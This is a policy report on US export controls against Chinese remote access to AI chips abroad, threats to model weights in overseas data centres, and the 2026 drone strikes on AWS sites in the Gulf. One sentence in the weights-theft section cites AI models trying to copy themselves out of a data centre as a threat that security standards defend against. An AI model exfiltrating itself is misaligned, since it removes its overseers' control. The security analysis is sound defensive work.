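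In May 2025 BIS warned chip suppliers that they might need a licence to supply a cloud company if they knew it would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now seems to take a stricter view of the period before its new rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, calls the new restriction "a logical extension of existing controls" and describes the older requirement as covering chips exported "for entities" with Chinese headquarters. That wording could include a cluster that a Malaysian company builds to order for a Chinese tenant, even if the tenant never owns a chip. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that rented out ordinary cloud capacity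 could defend itself by citing the 2009 and 2014 opinions, but one that bought chips specifically for a Chinese customer would probably have a weaker case.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026 before the November rule, estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents remotely. Remote access was the largest of the four sources of compute Zakaria counted.

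| Source of China's compute | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Zakaria began with clusters that companies were building abroad for Chinese customers. The largest source of uncertainty was a project in Johor, southern Malaysia, involving Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. He added projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and used tender documents and other reports to estimate rentals in American, European and other Asian data centres. He then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. He calculated the median and range with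 a simulation like the one Epoch AI used for smuggled chips.

The evidence is much firmer for some projects than for others. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought for a data centre in Jakarta. Rentals from neoclouds are much harder to estimate. Zakaria had heard of many Chinese customers asking neoclouds for capacity, but did not know how many got it. He also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

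The estimate is high but plausible. Countries other than the United States and China had very roughly 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. If all the compute rented by Chinese companies had been in those countries, it would have made up more than a third of their total. The true share is lower because some of the rented chips are in the United States.

In a companion article also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino reached the same total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents by a different method. He estimated that China's AI services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy at all times. If deployed inference chips are busy 55 percent of the time, that requires about 431,000 of them. Another 128,000 for training brings the minimum to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of China's stock is working at any moment, because many chips are in transit,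 newly installed or held in reserve. He divided the minimum by that share to get the total. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

The match only weakly supports Zakaria's rental figure. Corvino's minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents is far below the 1.8 million that Zakaria counted inside China, so Chinese companies could have met that demand without renting any chips. The amount above the minimum comes entirely from the assumption about idle chips.

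Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay when communicating with data centres abroad. A reader of his article objected that this delay should not prevent training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about the delay. The chips in a training run have to be close to one another, but the engineers can be anywhere, and the hard-drive trip shows one way to deliver the data. Combining clusters in Johor, Jakarta and Frankfurt into a single training run would be difficult, however.

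### The November 2026 rule

A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country in group D:5. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so sellers cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. Officials review applications case by case, so some rentals to Chinese companies may continue legally.

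Compute is significant if the combined TPP of all the chips involved exceeds 12 million. The total covers one data centre or several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with three buildings in Johor linked in this way therefore cannot apply the 12 million threshold to each building separately.

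The rule applies the same headquarters test to tenants as to buyers, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese. Data centres, foundries and exporters have to investigate direct and indirect ownership.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Thai data centre imports 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later offers them all to a Chinese developer. American regulations treat a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator would need a licence even if it had no part in the original export. The same requirement applies if the chips are in a foreign-made server.

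Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". For an operator that plans to expand, losing access to new Nvidia chips could be worse than a fine.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media or products in online shops, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations.

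The rule separately requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use the chips. Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but exporters have to report them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five.

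The exclusion does not cover renting. Oracle can receive chips in Johor without the new Malaysian licence, but it would need a licence to provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP there, unless the work fell under the recommender exemption.

### What 12 million TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a Chinese customer can use about 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each, before the data centre needs a licence. If the 300 servers in the hard-drive case had each held eight H100s, they would have totalled about 38 million TPP, more than three times the licence threshold.

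The faster the chips, the fewer it takes to reach the threshold. Nvidia's GB200 rack joins 72 Blackwell chips, and its published figures imply about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each chip, or a TPP of 40,000. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, quoted by Zakaria, that the B200, another Blackwell chip, has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100. At that TPP, the threshold is 300 chips, so a customer with four racks (288 chips) stays below it and a customer with five exceeds it. The newer GB300 is faster on 4-bit numbers, which raises its TPP to about 60,000 and lowers the threshold to 200 chips, fewer than three racks.

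This limit is strict compared with earlier policy. The cancelled AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP, more than twice as much, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

A developer willing to wait months could still train a useful model below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it used 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. On 760 H100s, the run would take about five months. Corvino thinks Chinese companies understate their training compute and adds 50 percent, which would lengthen the run to more than seven months. V3 was impressive two years ago, but the most capable models now need far more compute, for experiments as well as the final run.

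It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, because BIS refers to "an entity" in some passages and "companies" in others. If the limit applies to each customer, a data centre with ten unrelated Chinese customers could rent 750 H100s to each of them without a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies address the threshold and the method of adding up compute in their comments to BIS, due by January 19, 2027.

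### Ways around the rule

The simplest way to evade the rules is to rent through a front company. The company whose engineers had the hard drives first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, according to the Wall Street Journal. As Nvidia and its vendors began checking users more strictly, the Malaysian data centre asked to deal with a local company, so the Chinese company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Under the new rule such a tenant still counts as Chinese, but someone has to trace its ownership past the offshore parent to find out.

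An operator has other clues to a customer's identity, such as who pays, where its staff log in from and who comes to install the data. Login locations are easy to disguise, but the source of the money is harder to hide. At $2 per chip-hour, 2,400 H100s cost about $42 million a year, and a newly registered company with three local directors should have to show where that money comes from. Zakaria wants the US government to require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024 for American providers. The November rule calls for careful checks by data centres, but an operator that wants the business can accept plausible documents without investigating further.

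Developers can also split their work among operators. A developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000 without crossing the threshold at any of them, and no operator would see the total. This works well for inference, since different data centres can answer different users' requests, but badly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange results constantly. Researchers have found ways to train with less frequent exchanges, though these are somewhat less efficient. If the developer connected the sites itself, BIS might consider them linked, but the operators might not know.

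Chinese companies could not preserve the whole trade by splitting their rented chips across small sites, because at 760 H100s per site they would need about 1,350 sites to keep the million H100-equivalents in Zakaria's estimate. The rule should most affect large clusters built for a single Chinese customer, because these are the hardest to hide.

The recommender exemption is harder to police because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. To tell which task the chips were used for, an inspector would need detailed records of the work, which the customer has good commercial reasons to keep private.

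A Chinese company might also rent chips in the United States. The rule controls exports to data centres abroad and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not seem to apply there, though the US government could at least demand records from the data centre directly. Zakaria supports the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it in January 2026.

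BIS has few people to check any of this, and they would need the operator's account and billing records to find out who is using the chips. Its main advantage is that operators need to keep buying chips. A large company that plans to expand for years therefore risks a lot by serving one forbidden customer. This threat is weaker against a small company that exists mainly to serve such a customer, because it may close when BIS finds out.

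### The case against the rule

One objection is that American suppliers and their partners will lose business. At $2 an hour, a million H100s in constant use would bring in about $18 billion a year. Large customers pay less and chips are sometimes idle, so the real figure is probably lower, but still large. Some of the loss would be temporary, because AI chips are scarce and other customers would rent much of the capacity. A data centre in Johor built for one Chinese tenant might still take a long time to find another.

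Critics of export controls also warn that the controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Zakaria's estimate of the compute that Chinese companies rent exceeds his estimate for all the AI chips they have made, so domestic chips could not replace it in the short run. The warning is stronger over five or ten years, since guaranteed customers make new factories easier to finance. In the meantime, some developers may turn to smuggled chips.

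Supporters reply that controls on shipments achieve much less if the same companies can rent the chips. By Zakaria's figures, Chinese companies rented more than twice as much compute as they had smuggled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing protections on remote access closer to the existing ones on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The supporters have a good argument for restricting large training clusters but a less persuasive one for restricting small rentals, which is presumably why BIS set a threshold.

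Much of the burden of the licensing rules falls on partner countries. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for its advanced chips even if it has never had a Chinese customer, while an American competitor in Malaysia can receive the same chips without one. The Malaysian company could lose contracts while it waits for a licence. For a government that wants its own AI industry, this is worse than losing some Chinese tenants. Exempting American companies does make the rules easier to enforce, because American courts and regulators can reach those companies.

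Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule does not give evidence of diversion for each of the five countries. The evidence looks uneven. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand feature in major smuggling cases. INF Tech's cluster is in Indonesia, but renting those chips was not diversion under the old rules. Brazil does not appear in the largest known cases.

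The way the administration made the rule has also drawn criticism. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comment. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS has to interpret and enforce a rule it didn't write, so the unclear passages on earlier deployments and on how to add up customers' compute may cause it more trouble than usual.

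### How the five countries may respond

The United States needs the five governments' help. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties including import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. BIS could also put individual companies on the Entity List, which would cut them off from many American goods.

Malaysia had begun to tighten its controls before the rule. In July 2025, a month after the hard-drive report, it started requiring a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. The permit applies only to chips that leave the country, so it does not affect a Chinese customer that uses them in Johor. Malaysian officials, who had to ask Washington for the names of the chip importers, will also find it hard to detect front companies among data-centre tenants.

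Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and the authorities did not know where they ended up. Singapore can use fraud law when a buyer lies to a supplier about who will use the hardware, and could also use it when a tenant lies to a data centre. If a Chinese company rents openly and the operator ignores the American threshold, Singapore's prosecutors would need another offence.

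All five governments have to decide how much help to give. Chinese tenants help pay for data centres that employ local people and use local power, but almost every operator depends on American chips. That dependence gives Washington leverage for now. The February deadline will be the first test of whether operators apply for licences, drop their Chinese customers or try to hide them.

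## How model weights could be stolen from a data centre abroad

A Chinese company that rents American chips gets computing power, but not the models that American companies run on similar chips. To get those, it would need the model weights, which are copied to every data centre that serves the model. The owner may never notice a theft of weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas a smuggled server is eventually found to be missing.

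### What a thief could take

| What a data centre holds | What a thief gains |
|---|---|
| Model weights | A finished model, free of the developer's safeguards and monitoring |
| Training code and records of experiments | Methods for building better models |
| Customer data | Trade secrets, personal information and leads for further spying |
| Designs of custom chips and networks | Help in building a rival cluster, and knowledge of this one's weak points |

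Weights matter most because they combine the results of every expensive part of AI development. RAND (2024), a research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words). At that price, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens with GPT-4 before spending as much as OpenAI spent on training it.

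The thief would also need the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, but might be able to infer it from the weights. One server with eight Blackwell chips has enough memory for a terabyte of weights. A government that wanted the model for its own hackers would need far less hardware than a company serving millions of customers.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. However, a thief who has only the methods still has to find the chips and data to train a model. Most people who know the methods work in the developer's offices, so a data centre abroad raises the risk of stolen methods less than the risk of stolen weights.

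Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. RAND points out that there is no reason to guard copies of a model that its developer has released to the public. By the same logic, a stolen model is worth little once anyone can download an equally good one. If a developer is six months ahead of the best free models when it releases a model, a thief who gets the weights four months later has two months to benefit from them.

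Some of the damage lasts even after the stolen model is out of date. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models come out. AI companies increasingly use their best models for their own research, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states. A thief who used a stolen model for research would keep the results.

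### The public record

There is no publicly documented theft of a leading model's weights from an overseas data centre.

RAND knows of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and a second that arguably counts. Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023 after Meta gave copies to researchers. In early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its early customers. Neither leak required anyone to break into a data centre. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and reportedly learned details of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models.

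The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Also, the largest sites in the Gulf are only now opening, so spies have had little time to try to steal weights from them.

### How a thief could get in

RAND lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Many are purely digital, such as exploiting outdated software, and work equally well whether the servers are in Ohio or Johor. Location matters more when the thief needs access to staff or the building, or a court order.

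Nearly all the experts RAND interviewed were worried about insiders. A spy agency can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. This happens in the developer's home country too, and the people with the most direct access to weights are often the developer's own researchers. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, some weights are still on researchers' laptops. A foreign site adds local technicians, guards and cleaners. An American employer may find it hard to check these workers' backgrounds, and the host country's intelligence service could threaten some of their families.

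Contractors can misuse their access wherever they are. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, learned that a few contractors at outside companies had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had been open for several weeks and that nobody took any weights. The contractors could ask the models questions, which gave them much less than a copy of the weights would have.

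AI models may themselves act as insiders by trying to copy themselves out of a data centre, which Thiergart and colleagues include among the threats to defend against. This risk, too, depends little on which country the servers are in.

Physical access is useful to ordinary criminals as well as spies. Experts estimate that thieves took more than $100 million worth of AI data-centre components between June and late October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*). A stolen chip contains no weights because its memory goes blank when it loses power, but a stolen unencrypted storage drive may contain them.

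A spy inside the building might prefer to leave a listening device. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, describes side-channel attacks, which measure a machine's power use, sound or electromagnetic field to work out what it is doing. Such an attack is unlikely to extract a terabyte of data, but it could extract an encryption key, which is short. The attack works the same in any country, but abroad the developer depends on the host's police and army to protect the building and, in the worst case, has to fear them.

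Compromised equipment is a problem everywhere because American and foreign data centres buy from many of the same factories. Lee cites a 2018 attack on Super Micro's supply chain, but that case is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to the company's circuit boards. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. A foreign site adds local distributors and repair companies to the supply chain, though, so more people handle the equipment before it is installed.

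Many companies rent space for their servers in a shared building, an arrangement called colocation. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that an American company's servers could be inches away from those of a Chinese tenant. The tenant's technicians would have a reason to be in the room and could plant a device or swap a part. Shah and Feldman report that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The largest AI campuses are therefore less exposed than the smaller sites where companies run models close to their users.

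Colocation is common in the United States too, but the risk is probably higher in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are expanding in the same crowded markets as American companies, and landlords rarely reveal who their other tenants are. Shah and Feldman argue that weaker oversight also makes tampering easier overseas. That is plausible for some countries, but they give no figures comparing foreign sites with American ones. A developer can reduce the risk by renting a whole building or requiring the landlord to name the other tenants.

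A host government may be able to obtain model weights without stealing them. Brookings notes that governments can have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. The American government has such powers at home, but a foreign site adds a second government with its own interests. RAND mostly assumes in its assessments that a foreign state is trying to take the weights in secret, but it warns that companies will find it much harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

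### American data centres are exposed too

In 2025 Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security, concluded that every AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese espionage, including those still under construction in the United States. Its researchers spent a year on the project and visited a major American company's data centre with former special forces soldiers who specialise in cyberespionage. Perrigo described the findings for TIME in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

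In one reported attack, someone stole intellectual property from the AI data centre of a top American company. The account does not say that the thief took weights, and outsiders cannot check it because it comes from interviews and does not name the company. A former OpenAI researcher also described two weaknesses that could have let state hackers steal weights. Someone had reported one of these on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but it went unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated and that a board committee oversaw its security programme.

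Gladstone earns money by advising on such risks, and Perrigo saw only a redacted version of its report. Still, the finding fits RAND's 2024 conclusion that standard products and practices could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Bringing every server back to the United States would remove the threats from the host government and some local staff, but most threats would remain.

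### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None specified |
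| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort by a state they are meant to withstand. Leading states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that SL5 is meant to stop. Thiergart and colleagues compare an operation of the second kind to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The task force behind the draft standard wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

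*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. The companies' own statements are harder to place on this scale. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, but explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states that target the company from the threats they are meant to stop. Anthropic's safety levels are a separate system from RAND's security levels, despite the similar names. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended security at about SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These were targets for future models, and the framework did not state what level the company had reached.

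Anthropic has since done more. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by April the company's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It did not claim that it could stop a determined state. Under its current safety policy, Anthropic describes its plans for further security improvements as public goals and "not hard commitments".

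If the leading companies are at about SL3, they can probably stop a criminal gang in Kuala Lumpur or Abu Dhabi, but not Chinese intelligence or a host government that makes the theft a priority. A developer that rents space abroad also relies on its partner's security. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, including checks against insiders and tests by authorised hackers.

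### Encryption while a model is running

A developer can encrypt weights on a drive or on their way to another country. Running the model is harder, because the chip needs the actual numbers to calculate with. Confidential computing protects them at this stage by keeping the unencrypted weights inside a sealed-off part of the hardware. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The developer sends the encrypted weights to the foreign site but keeps the decryption key at home.
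2. The chip there uses a secret built into it at the factory to sign a report on its identity and the software it is running.
3. The developer's server checks the report and, if it approves, sends the key in a form that only that protected system can open.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the server cannot read, and encrypts sensitive data again before it leaves.

Even an operator with every administrator password would then see only scrambled data. Local staff could not hand over the weights even under a court order, because they would not have the key. The developer could also refuse to send the key the next time the machines restarted if it lost trust in the site.

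Confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection. In October 2025 university researchers showed that inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory could defeat the protection on recent Intel and AMD processors. A foreign operator, or a government that has seized the building, would have plenty of time to carry out such an attack. Confidential computing must therefore be combined with guards, sealed racks and chips that erase their secrets if someone opens them.

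### Limits on outgoing data

A data centre receives short questions and sends back short answers, while the weights are enormous. A developer can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data can leave:

time to copy the weights = size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

Copying one terabyte of model weights out of a data centre would take 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 9 days, which would give the security team much more time to notice. At half a megabit per second, it would take six months, and by then the model might not be worth stealing. A thief could shorten these times by compressing the weights, so the developer should assume a smaller file when limiting the speed of outgoing data. The limit should also be built into the network hardware, because a hacker who controlled the software could otherwise raise it.

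But customers need the same connection. A 500-token answer is about 2,000 bytes of text, so 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 600 answers a second, which might suit a research cluster. A site that sends 60,000 answers a second needs a full gigabit, and one that produces images or video needs far more. A thief at such a site could hide the weights in normal traffic and, using a tenth of a gigabit connection's capacity, copy them in 22 hours.

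The limit therefore works best at training sites and worst at busy inference sites, which many companies build abroad to serve local users. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered the limit extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and would seriously hamper legitimate work. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version in 2025. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and staff have to approve each exception.

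Thiergart and colleagues would go further and keep the most sensitive weights on networks with no outside connection. Developers would have to make larger transfers between sites on encrypted drives under guard. Under this rule, a developer could still train a model at a single foreign campus, but would struggle to split a training run between that campus and one in Texas.

### Two-person access and vetted staff

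An employee could carry model weights out on a drive, which a limit on network traffic would not prevent. Anthropic requires any employee who needs access to weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time.

If one employee in a hundred would help a thief, and employees made that choice independently, only one pair in 10,000 would both be willing. Their choices are not independent if the same government can threaten both, so at a foreign site the second person should be in another country, out of reach of the host's police. Two-person access also does little against a hacker who bypasses the approval system.

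Vetting reduces the number of likely accomplices. The draft SL5 standard has five levels of staff checks, with stricter checks for people who have more access. For the most sensitive jobs, the employer interviews the candidate and their references, monitors their work closely and restricts what they can do after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. Vetting is presumably harder abroad, where records may be unavailable, local law may forbid some questions and the host government may expect the company to hire its citizens.

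### American-operated zones on foreign campuses

A developer can also keep most local staff away from the servers. In an American-operated zone, local companies supply the land, power and cooling, while an American company controls the doors, the network, the administrator accounts and the encryption keys. When the US Commerce Department announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, it said American companies would operate the data centres there. G42 is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to run it.

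This arrangement protects fairly well against other tenants and curious employees of the local partner. Technicians still have to be escorted in to repair pumps and cables. The zone also remains on the host's territory and under its laws unless the two governments agree otherwise. Outsiders cannot judge how secure the Abu Dhabi arrangements are, because the governments have not published detailed security terms.

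The surest protection is to keep the most valuable weights at home and use foreign sites for older or smaller models. The developer then loses some business, because foreign customers want the best models too, and an expensive campus is left with less valuable work. Since BIS dropped its unenforced export control on weights, developers can largely decide this themselves, unless a chip licence or an agreement between governments sets conditions.

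### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission usually breaks the terms of service, but it is less clear whether this legally counts as theft.

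The copy is usually weaker than the original, especially on tasks the questions did not cover, and the rival still needs chips to train it. But the rival avoids much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers, and does not have to bribe anyone or enter a building.

In September 2026 three American security agencies warned that six Chinese AI companies had used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

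Developers can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, limit how much each account can ask and hide the reasoning behind the model's answers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) explains that direct campaigns may be fairly simple to stop this way, but that it is much harder to stop a company from buying conversations other people have had with the model. The location of the chips makes no difference, because a company in Shenzhen can learn just as much from a model's answers whether the servers are in Virginia or Abu Dhabi.

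## War damage to data centres in the Gulf

A wartime enemy can achieve its aim by disabling a data centre, without stealing any data. On March 1, 2026, in the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

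### The strikes of March 1

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, the others should take over.

The first UAE site failed at about 4:30 pm local time. The first AWS notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, referred to "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire" and did not mention drones. Firefighters cut off both the mains power and the generators that would normally keep a data centre running during a power cut.

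CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, citing Business Insider, reports further damage from water in one building, where the flooding was more than an inch deep and over a dozen racks of cloud servers failed. The second UAE site shut down after a small fire. Business Insider described the impact there as indirect, but AWS said drones had directly struck both UAE sites. In Bahrain, a drone landed near the building and one zone lost power.

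Two of the UAE region's three zones were now offline. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Three large Emirati banks, two payments companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, reported problems. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* reported that Amazon's main storage service improved at accepting new data before it could reliably retrieve customers' existing data.

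AWS's forecasts kept getting worse. On March 2 it expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections. On April 30 it warned that repairs would take several more months, with billing still suspended, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). On September 15 it told customers that some of their data was permanently lost. The loss covered everything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in the first UAE zone to fail, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

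Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. It is not publicly known whether any of that work ran in the Gulf. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that the more sensitive government work stays in US-only facilities, though some contractors' data might have been at the damaged sites. Iran therefore probably gained little militarily, and the disruption to civilians is much better documented than any military effect.

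### Later strikes and threats

On March 31 the IRGC named 18 companies as targets and threatened to hit one of their facilities for every assassination in Iran. The list in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* includes Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and the UAE's G42, but not Amazon, which was the next company to suffer damage.

Bahrain's interior ministry reported that an Iranian attack had set a company's facility on fire. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). The burning building reportedly belonged to Batelco, a telecoms company that hosts AWS equipment. On April 2 the IRGC claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai.

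The Bahrain claim is well supported, because AWS lost a second zone there in April and its whole Bahrain region went offline. The Oracle claim is much weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims it has hit Oracle data center in Dubai* reported that Emirati officials had not confirmed any hit on infrastructure in Dubai.

In July the IRGC said its missiles had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain, in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. AWS did not confirm this on its status page, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). The lack of confirmation is weak evidence against the claim, because the region had been offline since April and another strike would not have caused a new outage.

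Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. On April 3 an IRGC general published a video with satellite imagery of the site and said Iran would attack it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. The campus evidently escaped serious damage, since its first two buildings were complete by December.

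### Why the backup zones failed

Cloud companies plan for fires, floods and broken equipment, which rarely hit two separate sites at once. If three zones each have a 1 percent chance of a long outage in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance that at least two zones have one that year is about 0.03 percent.

Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of a war in which each zone has a 50 percent chance of being hit. Half of such wars would disable two or more zones, so war adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk, more than 80 times the original figure. These invented numbers illustrate why extra zones protect well against accidents but poorly against an enemy who chooses the targets.

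Amazon could avoid this problem by putting its zones farther apart, but copying data between them would then take longer. The zones in each AWS region are all within 100 kilometres of one another (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). A signal can travel that distance and back in about a millisecond, so a bank can wait for a second zone to store each payment before confirming it to the customer. A round trip between Dubai and Frankfurt takes at least 50 milliseconds, so companies usually send copies to distant regions with a short delay, and may lose the most recent transactions in a disaster.

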